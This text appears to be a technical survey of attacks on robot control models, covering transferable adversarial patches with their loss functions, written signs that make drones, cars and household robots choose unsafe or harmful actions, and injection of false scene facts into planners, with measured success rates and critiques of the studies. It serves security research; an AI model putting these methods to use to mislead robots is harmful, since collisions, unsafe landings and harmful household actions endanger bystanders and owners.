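Freezing a robot can be dangerous, although stopping is often the safest thing for a robot arm to do. Wang, Li and colleagues give examples such as a vehicle that stops suddenly in traffic or a robot that halts in the middle of surgery. A frozen robot can also look as if it has finished its task or is waiting for the next one, so monitors that detect unusual movements may not flag it, and an operator may take some time to realise that it is not following instructions.

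## Patches that work on models the attacker has not seen

Most of the attacks in the previous section need the weights of the model that controls the robot. If a company keeps those weights private, the attacker has to build the patch on another model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the robot's model, called the victim.

*Manipulation Facing Threats* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this difference matters by testing patches built at four levels of attacker knowledge. It tested them in simulation on OpenVLA and on LLaRA, a VLA made from the VLM LLaVA.

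| Attacker's level | Model used to build the patch | Images and text used | LLaRA failure rate | OpenVLA failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | – | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| Black box | VLM that the victim was made from | General photographs and questions | 17.4% | 40.8% |
| Robotic black box | VLM that the victim was made from | The same, plus robot scenes and instructions | 19.3% | 38.3% |
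| Grey box | The victim | General photographs and questions | 20.5% | Not tested |
| White box | The victim | The same, plus robot scenes and instructions | 94.5% | 100% |

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the black-box patch raised the average failure rate by 3.4 points on LLaRA and not at all on OpenVLA. These averages don't support their conclusion that even an attacker with minimal information can significantly compromise a VLA. On OpenVLA, failures fell from 55% to 5% on one task and rose from 10% to 50% on another. Swings like these in both directions look more like noise from a small number of runs than the effect of an attack.

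The grey-box result is more surprising. The attacker had LLaRA's full weights, but the failure rate rose by only 6.5 points because the patch was optimised without any images of robot scenes. In this experiment, the attacker needed both the right model and the right kind of images.

### Why patches aimed at actions rarely transfer

UADA, the attack that pushes each movement towards its farthest limit, follows the gradient from OpenVLA's action bins back through the language model to the pixels. The optimisation exploits anything along that route that changes the output, including quirks specific to those weights. A model with other weights may not share these quirks, and a flow-based model such as π0 has no action bins.

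*When Robots Obey the Patch* shows that a patch's effect can drop sharply on other models. UADA patches built on simulated frames made every run fail on OpenVLA itself. On a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO task sets, the robot completed 41.25% of its tasks, compared with 98.25% without a patch. On π0 the patches had almost no effect, and the robot completed 91.5% of its tasks, compared with 92.0% without a patch.

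The paper reporting these tests suggests that UADA patches resemble a robot gripper because they overfit to the surrogate's robot. That is probably only part of the explanation, because *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* describes patches that also look like robot arms, even though they are optimized without using actions.

### Image features as a common target

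Several later attacks target the features that the vision encoder and projector pass to the language model. Developers often start from the same or similar encoders. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, starts from OpenVLA's. If two encoders represent a scene in related ways, a patch that distorts one representation may also distort the other.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* offers some evidence. Its team fed the same images to a surrogate and a target model and fitted a linear map from one set of features to the other. The map explained about 65% of the variance, and the directions that the two sets shared most strongly had correlations close to 1. The team then assumes that the relationship has the form

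f_target(x) = f_surrogate(x) · A + e(x)

where A is the linear map and e is whatever the map misses. From this it derives a lower limit on how far a patch moves the target's features:

‖Δ_target‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δ_surrogate‖ − ε

Here Δ is the change in features that the patch causes, σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction, and ε is the largest change in e. If σ were 0.5 and ε were 1, a patch that moved the surrogate's features by 10 would move the target's by at least 4.

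The derivation is correct, but the team gives no values for σ or ε. If A maps even one direction to zero, σ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. A large change in features also may not change what the robot does. The formula therefore gives a reason to try the approach but does not prove that it works.

### EDPA: disturbing the embeddings

The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), published in October 2025, uses only the parts of a VLA that turn images and words into embeddings. The attacker needs the weights of those parts but not of the language model, and doesn't have to know the action format or the type of robot. The optimisation loop is much the same as UADA's but uses a different loss.

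Let p_i be the embedding of tile i in the clean image, p′_i its embedding when the patch is in view, and w_j the embedding of word j in the instruction. There are N tiles and M words. EDPA's first objective concerns the match between image and text:

L_align = (1/NM) · Σ_i Σ_j | cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w_j) |

Suppose a tile that shows a bowl has a similarity of 0.3 with the word "bowl", and the patch lowers it to 0.1, which adds 0.2 to the sum. Raising the similarity to 0.5 would add the same amount, so the formula rewards a change in either direction, even though the aim is to break the match.

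The other objective moves the attacked image's features away from the clean ones:

L_contrast = −(1/N) · Σ_i log [ exp(cos(p_i, p′_i)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(p_i, p′_k)/τ) ]

The fraction in brackets is close to 1 when each clean tile is far more similar to its own attacked version than to those of other tiles. The constant τ sets how sharply the formula separates similar from dissimilar tiles. The attacker maximizes the loss, which lowers the fraction. The embedding for the bowl's position may then look more like bare table than like a bowl.

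EDPA uses a weight of 0.8 for L_contrast and 0.2 for L_align. Every weighting tested was effective on OpenVLA. The failure rate on π0 rose as L_contrast received more weight, so disturbing the image features seems to matter more for that model than disturbing their match with the words.

The next table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO task sets. The "base model" is the general version before fine-tuning for LIBERO.

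| What is in view | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| Random-noise patch | 46.7% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| EDPA patch built on the base model | 75.1% | 29.8% | 23.9% |
| EDPA patch built on the victim's own encoder | 100% | 64.8% | 46.1% |

The word "model-agnostic" in the paper's title refers to the method, which an attacker can apply to many models, and not to the finished patch. The headline results in the bottom row come from a new patch for each victim, built with that victim's encoder weights. When the attacker has only the base model, the patch loses much of its effect, even though the two models are closely related. On π0, the failure rate is only 4.5 points higher than with random noise.

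OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and the experimenters pasted a separate patch into each camera's image. A single printed patch in a room cannot reproduce this setup, because the wrist camera sees it from a constantly changing position. The two right-hand columns are therefore weak evidence of what one printed patch would achieve.

Changing the task reduced the patches' success less than changing the model did. Patches built on the Spatial tasks made OpenVLA fail every run in the other three task sets. They made π0 fail 48.3% of runs in those sets, close to the 51.5% for patches built on the sets themselves. The gap was wider on OpenVLA-OFT, with failure rates of 55.1% and 73.2%.

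The developers also looked at OpenVLA's attention weights, which determine how much information each word takes from each image tile. Without a patch, the sampled words took information mostly from the arm and the relevant objects. Random noise hardly changed this in the model's first layer, but with an EDPA patch the attention concentrated on the patch, even though EDPA's loss has no term that targets attention.

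### UPA-RFAS: adding attention and meaning

*When Robots Obey the Patch*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, describes an attack that makes the shift in attention an explicit goal. The attack is called UPA-RFAS, short for Universal Patch Attack via Robust Feature, Attention, and Semantics. The attacker has full gradient access to one surrogate model and uses nothing from the victim model.

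The first two terms of the loss act on the surrogate's features. One sums the absolute changes in those features, so it rewards moving them farther. The other resembles EDPA's contrastive loss but compares images instead of tiles, and mainly affects the direction in which the features move.

The attention term compares the model's attention with and without the patch. For the words that already draw most heavily on the image, the program calculates d_patch, the extra share of attention that goes to the patch, and d_other, the extra share that goes elsewhere. If a word gave 5% of its attention to the patch's position before and 45% afterwards, d_patch is 0.40. The attacker maximises the average of

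d_patch − λ · max(0, d_other) − max(0, m − (d_patch − d_top))

where d_top is the largest gain by any single tile outside the patch, and λ and m are constants. The last term is a penalty that disappears once the patch gains at least m more than its strongest competitor. Since the program moves, rotates and skews the patch during optimisation, the patch has to attract attention from many positions.

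Attention alone doesn't determine what the model gets from the patch, so the semantic term gives the patch a misleading meaning. If v is the average feature of the tiles it covers, t the feature of the current instruction and q_k the feature of a common robot word such as "put" or "left", the attacker maximises

α · log Σ_k exp(v · q_k / τ) − β · v · t

This draws the patch's features towards general action and direction words and away from the user's request. The constants α and β balance the two effects. The patch contains no readable text.

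The "robust" in the name refers to how the program prepares its training images. Earlier work on image classifiers found that adversarial examples transfer better when the attacker builds them on a model trained to resist attacks. Training a large VLA that way would take a great deal of computation, so UPA-RFAS imitates it by altering the images instead. It first makes tiny changes to each image that cancel as much of the patch's effect on the features as possible, then improves the patch on these harder images.

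The developers removed parts of the attack one at a time to see which ones matter, and tested how well each version transferred from OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT. A lower robot success rate means a stronger attack.

| Version of UPA-RFAS | Robot's average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 61.50% |
| Without the harder images | 62.25% |
| Without the attention term | 62.50% |
| Without the semantic term | 63.50% |
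| Without the distance term | 64.00% |
| Without the contrastive term | 70.75% |
| Without either feature term | 85.75% |

The feature terms account for nearly all of the attack's effect. Each average comes from about 400 runs, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance, and there is no clear evidence that the attention term, the semantic term or the harder images help. Some word choices in the semantic term may even weaken the attack. The robot's success rate was 71.25% with action words alone and 75.00% with direction words alone, both higher than with no semantic term.

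### How far the patch travels, and how large it has to be

The developers tested UPA-RFAS on three kinds of victim model. As in the UADA tests, "simulated" and "physical" describe the frames used to build the patch, and every run takes place in the LIBERO simulator. The table gives the robot's average success rate with a patch covering 5% of the image.

| Victim and setting | No patch | Strongest earlier attack | UPA-RFAS |
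|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks, simulated | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks, physical | 98.25% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task set, simulated | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task set, physical | 97.00% | 84.50% | 61.50% |
| π0, simulated | 92.00% | 88.50% | 86.00% |
| π0, physical | 92.00% | 89.00% | 83.50% |

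UPA-RFAS clearly beats the earlier attacks on OpenVLA-OFT, but that model is derived directly from the surrogate. π0 differs from the surrogate in its backbone, training data and how it produces actions, and a robot running it still completes more than four in five tasks when facing the patch. On π0, UPA-RFAS beats the strongest earlier attack by 5.5 points in the physical setting and 2.5 in the simulated one, and the smaller lead could well be due to chance.

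Patches also seem to work better when the surrogate and the victim share training data. In the simulated setting, each task set had its own victim. On the Long tasks, which the surrogate had been fine-tuned on, the victim's success rate fell to 3% under UPA-RFAS and to 3% or 4% under UADA. On the Object tasks, the same UADA patches left the success rate at 86% or higher.

The patch-size test starts from the setup in the table's fourth row, where the patch is built on OpenVLA and BridgeData V2 and the victim is a separate OpenVLA-OFT model for each task set.

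| Share of the image covered | Robot's average success rate |
|---|---|
| No patch | 97.00% |
| 3% | 79.75% |
| 5% | 61.50% |
| 7% | 39.00% |
| 10% | 20.75% |

These figures don't apply to π0. In the same setting, a 5% patch lowers success by 35.5 points on OpenVLA-OFT and by 8.5 points on π0. The study did not test whether a 10% patch would close that gap.

It is also unclear how much of the size effect comes from the patch's pattern. The developers suggest that a larger patch more consistently reaches the regions that matter for the robot's actions, so it may simply be blocking the view of them. The transfer tests did not include random-noise patches of the same sizes, which would have separated the two explanations. The effect of size is also less consistent within individual task sets than in the average. On Spatial, success was 28% with the 7% patch and 41% with the 10% patch.

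The developers attribute the weaker results in the physical setting partly to the way real robots smooth their movements, but this cannot explain the results in the table, which were obtained without a real robot. Their other explanation fits better, that real recordings contain more clutter, blur and variation in perspective than the simulator. They also tested printed patches on a real robot in a few trials of three tasks. All of the attacked runs failed, but there were too few to give a useful failure rate.

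### An attacker who sees only the start of the task

Attackers may also lack recordings of the task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, published in June 2026, assumes that the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 camera frames of a run, along with the robot's actions and positions, and must then design one fixed patch for the rest of the run. The paper calls this grey-box access, but the method still needs the model's attention maps and gradients, so it limits the attacker's view of the task much more than their knowledge of the model.

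To place the patch, the program takes the last available frame, measures how strongly each tile attracts attention from any word of the instruction, and chooses the small square with the highest total. It then optimises the pattern to move the centre of attention for each noun, such as "bowl", as far as possible from its original position, and to bend the robot's path.

For the second effect, the program samples 100 possible directions of travel and joins each to the path so far with a smooth curve r(t). It measures the curvature,

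κ = ‖r′ × r″‖ / ‖r′‖³

which is zero on a straight line and large in a tight bend. The patch then pushes the model's predicted movements towards the direction that would cause the sharpest bend.

With 30 frames, the patch caused an average failure rate of 81.0% on OpenVLA, against 58.9% for UADA built from the same frames. With only 10 frames, the patch's average fell to 58.7%. The team also ran the method on Hume, a VLA with a different architecture, and reached a failure rate of 84.2% with 30 frames. The Hume test applied the method to another model but didn't test whether a finished patch transfers between models.

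The study calls these figures attack success rates, but they are failure rates with no clean rate subtracted. Subtracting a clean rate taken from another paper would be risky because the runs may have been selected or counted differently. With UADA and 10 frames, the failure rate on the Long tasks was 12.0%, whereas OpenVLA normally fails nearly half the time, and the patch is unlikely to have made the robot that much more reliable.

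The comparison may also favour the new attack. Every method received 50 optimisation steps, while UADA typically uses thousands. The program places the patch on the part of the image the model attends to, which may cover the object the robot needs. The study did not test a random-noise patch in the same position, so it does not show how much of the attack's effect comes from hiding that object.

The tests on a real arm are more substantial than most in this field. The team mounted a printed 18 cm square patch facing the camera and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. As in the UR10e tests, the team did not use a random patch for comparison.

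An attacker would probably have to use the patch on a later run of the same task. Optimising the patch from 30 frames took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, and the attacker would then have to print it and put it in place. At six steps per second, LIBERO's step limits allow 37 to 87 seconds for a whole task.

### Choosing which object the robot mishandles

None of these transfer attacks lets the attacker choose what goes wrong. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, a different team from LIBERO's developers) introduces the Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA), which is meant to give the attacker that choice. The patch is a 25 cm square that lies on the table under an object. The attacker can disrupt the handling of a different object by moving the same patch under it, without optimising the patch again.

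The surrogate is FastWAM, a world action model, which is a robot policy that both chooses actions and predicts how the scene will change. During optimisation, the program draws the patch in the main and wrist camera views with the correct perspective, hiding any parts that objects in front of it would block. This solves the problem of the separate patches in the EDPA tests.

OAPA doesn't target the vision encoder. It changes the last set of internal features before FastWAM turns them into movements. If H is the clean set and H′ the attacked set, the program maximises one of two distances:

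D_RMS = rms(H′ − H) / rms(H)

D_cos = 1 − cos(H′, H)

The rms, or root mean square, is a measure of overall size. If the patch doubled every feature, D_RMS would be 1 and D_cos would be 0, because the features would change in size but not direction. Liu and colleagues made one patch with each distance, using only LIBERO's Long tasks, and then tested both on four models that they had not used to optimise the patches. Each figure below is an average success rate over 400 simulator runs.

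| Model | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | OAPA, D_RMS | OAPA, D_cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 48.75% | 35.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 81.00% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 74.50% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 66.25% | 49.25% | 50.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 49.00% | 24.25% | 26.00% |

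Two of the four unseen models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, are also world action models, and the other two, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, are VLAs. On these four models, OAPA lowers success by roughly 38 to 56 points more than a random patch in the same place. This is the strongest evidence so far that one patch can transfer between different kinds of robot models. It also suggests that attackers need not aim at the vision encoder, since patches aimed at features much closer to the action can transfer too.

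The OAPA patches were less effective on some tasks than on average. On the Spatial tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79% or 80% of runs with an OAPA patch, compared with 88% with a random patch. On the Object tasks, its success rate fell to about 35%, compared with 97% with a random patch.

UPA-RFAS does much better against π0 here than in its own paper, where success stayed at 83.50%. Liu and colleagues rebuilt it on FastWAM and placed it under objects, as they did with their own patch. Two of UPA-RFAS's developers also worked on OAPA, so the adaptation was probably competent. The surrogate, patch size and position all changed at once, and the random patch alone accounts for 17 of the points lost.

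The patch's effect depends on its position. π0's success rate was 24.25% when the D_RMS patch lay under a task object, and between 50.00% and 77.00% when the experimenters moved the patch to other places on the table. For all five models and both patches, the success rate was at least 24 percentage points lower with the patch under the object than in any of the three other positions.

To test the claim about choosing an object, the team used six Long tasks in which the robot has to move two objects, and placed the patch under the second. Across 300 runs on the five models, the robot completed the whole task 10 times with one patch and 7 times with the other. It had handled the first object correctly in 87% and 90% of the failed runs, respectively.

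That pattern is consistent with a patch that spoils only the second step. But a robot that performs two steps in order may fail at the second for many reasons, and any disturbance that builds up over time would produce the same pattern. Putting the patch under the first object and counting how often the robot still handles the second correctly would be a more convincing test, but the team reports no such count. The team also printed both patches and found that they disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no rates for those trials.

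## Written signs that a robot takes as commands

Optimising a patch usually requires the weights of some model, whereas a sign requires only that the robot's model can read. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of smart glasses and other wearable devices, points out that an attacker can put plausible text in the scene without knowing what the user will ask. The same is true of robots, whose models have to work out from context whether words are an order from the owner, a notice to heed or writing irrelevant to the task.

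Text in a scene can mislead a robot by mislabeling an object or by acting as a command. If someone sticks the word "sugar" on a jar of salt, a kitchen robot may misidentify the jar and fetch the wrong one while still acting on its owner's request. A written command can change what the robot does even when its model identifies everything correctly. For example, a car's model may detect every pedestrian on a crossing and still drive on because it treats a sign as an instruction to proceed. Testers can often catch a false label by asking the model what is in the picture, but this check may miss a command because the model can still answer every question correctly.

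Strictly speaking, only text that gives a command is environmental prompt injection, although studies of the subject also use text that doesn't. Text can also do harm without changing the model's answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies scene text that slows a robot down by making its model reason for too long.

### Typographic attacks, from CLIP to SceneTAP

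False labels came first. CLIP is a model with an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. To classify a picture I, a program compares it with several candidate descriptions t_k and picks the closest:

label = the t_k with the highest cos( f(I), g(t_k) )

Here f is the image encoder and g is the text encoder. A photograph of a radio and a photograph of the written word "radio" can both have embeddings close to that of the description "a radio". Suppose a picture of a teapot scores 0.30 for "teapot" and 0.18 for "radio". If adding a sticker with the word "radio" changes the scores to 0.24 and 0.29, the program labels the teapot a radio.

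*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing this effect, known as a typographic attack, in 2021. The study also cites SCAM, a large collection of real-world typographic attacks, on which 99 VLMs lost 26% of their accuracy on average. SCAM's developers found that text pasted into a picture by software had much the same effect as real handwriting. That makes digital tests of signs more credible, at least for labels.

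The first attacks of this kind on VLMs placed words in the picture at random. Qraitem and colleagues later had a VLM write the misleading text and a supporting sentence, and put both in blank space at the top or bottom of the image. This works on a digital file but has no obvious equivalent in a street. SceneTAP (2025) moved the attack into real scenes. It uses a language model to plan text that suits the surroundings and to choose a place where the text is likely to deceive the targeted VLM but looks natural to people.

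Burbano and colleagues identify two weaknesses of SceneTAP as an attack on robots. It generates its text in a single attempt, so it can't improve a text that fails. It also designs a new text for each image, so the attacker has to know exactly what the camera will see. Neither is a serious problem when the target is a single photograph, but an attacker can't predict the exact angle from which a drone will approach a roof.

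### How CHAI searches for a sign

CHAI, an attack that Burbano and colleagues developed for drones and cars, searches over many images instead of making a single attempt. The attacker has black-box access and prepares the sign offline. They might then paint the message on a rooftop they own, or hold up a display and take it away afterwards.

In one example from the study, a car's model correctly decided to stop for pedestrians even though someone held a sign telling it to go. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the same word, the model decided to go. Someone who tested only one handmade sign could easily have concluded that the model was safe, so it is useful to search across different versions.

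Let π stand for a complete sign, meaning its wording and its appearance. The search looks for the sign that produces the attacker's answer on as many images as possible:

maximise over π: Σ_i 1[ f(p, g(I_i, π)) = y_i ]

Here g pastes the sign into image I_i, f is the target model, p is its usual prompt, and y_i is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker has no gradients to follow and there are very many possible phrases, so CHAI splits the work into two stages.

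The first stage builds a short dictionary of phrases. A language model receives a description of the robot's task, the target's prompt, the attacker's goal and a word limit, and generates a phrase. A program then pastes the phrase into several images in plain high-contrast colours and records how often the target gives the desired answer. The language model uses the earlier phrases and their scores to generate another.

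The second stage uses the cross-entropy method to search over phrases and colours together. The program draws a batch of random signs, tests them, keeps the best ones and makes similar signs more likely in the next batch. In the simplest case, the new probability of a group of signs is its share of the best signs. If 6 of the 10 best signs had light letters on a dark background, that group would have a probability of 0.6 in the next batch. After several batches, most draws come from combinations that have already worked.

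The method can also vary the text's font, size, rotation and position, but the experiments varied only the wording and colours, with at most ten phrases per dictionary, to limit the number of queries. A longer search might therefore achieve higher rates than those reported. Access to the weights seems to help little, since a white-box version that adjusted the text's colours and position did about as well as the black-box version on InternVL, the open-weights model.

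### Results on landing, driving and tracking

The researchers tested CHAI on GPT-4o and InternVL in three tasks. In the landing task, a drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded one. In the DriveLM task, the attacker uses a sign to try to make the model choose an unsafe action, such as driving on or turning while people are crossing. The third task uses CloudTrack, a system that searches drone footage for an object that matches a description. If the drone is looking for a missing police car, for example, one model finds all the cars in view, and a VLM then checks whether each is the police car. The attacker puts words on an ordinary car so that the drone follows it.

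The researchers used just over a hundred images. The driving images come from recordings of real streets, and the images for the two drone tasks come from a simulator that varied the drone's position and camera angle. A program pasted the signs into the images. The table gives clean rates and attack success rates on images that the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, CHAI | InternVL, clean | InternVL, CHAI |
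|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0.00% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| DriveLM | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
| CloudTrack | 0.00% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 66.50% |

For GPT-4o, these rates are within about a percentage point of those on the images used in the search, so the signs work about as well on new images. This is partly because the researchers searched for one sign that would work on many images. When they instead designed a separate landing sign for each image, the success rate on those images rose from 72.75% to 84.35%, but the rate on new images fell to 48.44%.

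The evidence on InternVL is weaker. In the driving task, CHAI raised the rate by only 18 points, and the two rates being compared each have a reported spread of about 15 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, a model may become easier to attack this way as it gets better at reading, unless its developers also teach it which text to ignore.

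CHAI's advantage over SceneTAP is largest where the text has to change a decision. On the images used in the search, SceneTAP reached 77.00% on GPT-4o in CloudTrack, compared with 92.00% for CHAI. In CloudTrack the model only has to identify an object, so a false label is enough. In the landing task, where the model has to choose a course of action, SceneTAP reached 6.25% and CHAI 72.75%.

CHAI's signs include false labels as well as commands. In one CloudTrack example, the text that worked best repeated words from the operator's search description. Without the text, the VLM rejected a civilian car because it lacked police features. With the text added, it accepted the car because of those words. The attacker must know or guess the description, and Burbano and colleagues assume that it has leaked.

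With simulated rain over the image and the sign, CHAI's success rate on GPT-4o stayed at 72% for landing but fell to about 80% for CloudTrack. On InternVL it rose by about 10 points in both tasks, which is hard to interpret without a rate for rainy images with no attack. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM, but these were single examples without success rates. Passers-by who cannot read such a sign would be less likely to suspect it.

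The team also tried an adversarial patch on the landing task, attacking LLaVA with full access to its weights. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the attack success rate from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. The team didn't attack LLaVA with signs, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for signs. But they suggest that the kind of patch that easily disrupts OpenVLA's movements may be a poor way to make a VLM give a particular answer in words.

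### Wording and appearance

To see which part of CHAI's search matters, the researchers tested its two halves separately. One version optimised the colours of a weak phrase or a random one from the dictionary. The other used the phrases from the dictionary in plain colours such as black and white. All figures are attack success rates, and the DriveLM rows cover only attempts to make the car drive on.

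| Task and model | Optimised colours only | Dictionary wording only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 6.30% | 25.50% | 72.75% |
| Landing, InternVL | 26.00% | 58.75% | 66.43% |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 0.00% | 86.54% | 92.00% |
| CloudTrack, InternVL | 40.52% | 84.85% | 92.50% |
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 58.33% | 66.15% | 84.23% |
| DriveLM, InternVL | 43.13% | 50.62% | 55.21% |

Wording alone works better than colours alone in every row. The difference is very large for GPT-4o on CloudTrack but only 7 or 8 points on DriveLM, where even a random phrase from the dictionary is a plausible driving instruction.

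The comparison probably overstates how much wording matters in the two drone tasks, because the researchers deliberately gave the colours-only version a SceneTAP phrase that was not the best one. SceneTAP itself reached 77% on CloudTrack with GPT-4o, so the 0% in the table is mostly due to a poor phrase.

Colours still matter a great deal in some cases. For landing with GPT-4o, adding them to the dictionary wording raised the success rate by 47 points. Some of that gain may come from the wording, since the middle column seems to cover every phrase in the dictionary, whereas the full search can choose the best one.

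### A small vehicle and a simulated landing

For a physical test, the researchers printed the signs and placed them in front of a small robot car. A second robot car blocked its path, so the right command was to stop, but the signs were meant to make the model send the first car forward into a collision. The sign was on the second car in one set-up and to one side in the other.

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
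|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.28% | 17.40% |
| On the car ahead | 87.76% | 54.29% |
| To one side | 92.50% | 42.14% |

The printed signs worked about as well on GPT-4o as the digital ones, despite changes in lighting, distance and angle and distortion from the robot's camera. The percentages measure the model's answers to photographs from that camera, not collisions. The researchers compared the attack with scenes that had no sign. A comparison with blank or irrelevant signs would have shown how much of the effect came from the words.

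In one written explanation, GPT-4o described the car ahead and the sign on it, and mentioned that its own vehicle could hit walls or objects if it moved forward. It then cited the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the attack did not depend on hiding the obstacle or the risk.

In its explanation, GPT-4o treated the sign as information about the scene, even though it was worded as an order. Similarly, on DriveLM, the model justified an unsafe turn by citing a "traffic signal" that supposedly called for it. It may be easier to make a model misjudge what is safe than to make it knowingly follow a stranger's dangerous order.

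The closed-loop evidence comes from a drone simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof rather than the one covered in debris. With a sign declaring the debris-covered roof safe, it went there in 92% of runs, even though the height, angle and light kept changing during the approach. Burbano and colleagues don't say how many runs this covers. Their paper's introduction gives a top success rate of 95.5%, but the highest figure in its results tables is 92.5%.

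### Signs that ask a household robot to do harm

*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether writing on a wall can give a robot a new and harmful job, rather than make it do its existing job badly, as CHAI does. The paper calls this an indirect environmental jailbreak. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, and this one is indirect because the attacker cannot send the robot a prompt. The attacker also cannot see the robot's standing instructions, and these limits together are stricter than CHAI's.

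The attack program, Shawshank, alters and combines templates for harmful notices to produce new ones. A language model rewrites the most promising candidates to be short enough for a wall and close to the intended task. A stand-in VLM then predicts what a robot would do, and another model scores the plan for harm and success and suggests improvements. After up to ten of these cycles, a VLM recommends where to put the text.

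The researchers tested the notices on 544 scenes from AI2-THOR, a household simulator, with 3,957 harmful tasks such as damaging objects, hurting living things or invading someone's privacy. The robot had no instruction from its owner. Software blended the text into the camera images, and GPT-4o judged whether the resulting plan was harmful. In a second test, the robot had an ordinary task and the text was meant to stop it from planning that task correctly.

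| Model | Success rate of the harmful notice | Ordinary tasks planned correctly, clean | Ordinary tasks planned correctly, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 75% | 60% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 56% | 25% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5 | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 22% | 14% |

Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.5 are both newer than GPT-4o, but their attack success rates are at opposite ends of the range, so a later release date alone does not make a model safer. Qwen3-VL's rate may be high because Li and colleagues used other models from the same family to write and test the notices. Some of the low rates may reflect weak planning more than caution. DeepSeek-VL2 completed only 12% of ordinary tasks without an attack, such as putting a cup in a fridge, so it may also be unable to plan harmful ones, such as breaking the cup.

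The model complied with 29% of undisguised harmful requests when the researchers gave them directly, and with 57% when they put the same requests into the scene. The rate for optimised notices was 75% in the scene and apparently 46% as direct prompts. These results suggest that refusal training carries over poorly to text in a picture.

The position of the text made almost no difference, with success rates between 74% and 75% for floors, tables, walls and the camera lens. But the test used software overlays, which stay readable wherever the program puts them, so it cannot show much about position. Li and colleagues did not test a real robot. They also report a 56.6% drop in GPT-4o's planning, but a fall from 53% to 13% is a drop of about 75%, so their figure is either an error or the result of a calculation they don't explain.

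### False facts in the planner's text

In many robots, software first turns the camera image into text, such as a list of objects and their positions, and a language model plans from that text instead of the image. Two studies from August 2026 insert misleading text into this input. They show how a planner responds to hostile text, but not whether the robot would have read that text correctly from a sign through its camera.

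*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Environment State-Text Injection (ESTI). The planner reads text describing objects, their relations, what the robot can do with them, and the results of its last actions. ESTI changes a few of these records, without adding any orders, so that the attacker's goal looks like the natural way to carry out the owner's instruction. If the owner asks for bread, for instance, false records might lead the robot to pick up a tomato.

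The study compares ESTI with a plain command that has the same goal and appears in the same text. It measures how often the plan adopts the attacker's goal and how often that goal comes true in the simulator. Both rates cover only tasks that the planner completed without an attack, which were between 25% and 70% of tasks across the three simulated environments. The table gives averages over those environments.

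| Planner | Plain command, in the plan | Plain command, carried out | ESTI, in the plan | ESTI, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 34.6% | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 46.2% | 17.5% | 79.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 34.2% | 12.4% | 97.0% | 47.8% |

All three planners are 2026 models. GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus resist plain commands much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but all three usually accept false facts. The difference is largest in AI2-THOR, where Qwen-3.6-Plus followed the command in 5.8% of cases but based its plan on the false facts in every case. A model can learn to reject orders from strangers, but it needs to rely on some information about its surroundings to plan.

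The false facts have to look right, however. In AI2-THOR with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ESTI's success at the planning stage fell from 100% to 12.5% when the researchers stopped matching each false fact to the appropriate kind of record, and to 37.5% when the altered records no longer agreed with each other. A plain command did better than either weakened version, at 88.5%.

In most settings, fewer than half of the attacks also succeeded in the simulator. The planner might choose the attacker's object when the robot could not reach it, or might leave out a step. A study that scores only the model's answer, as most of the CHAI tests do, may therefore overstate how often an attack would have the intended physical result.

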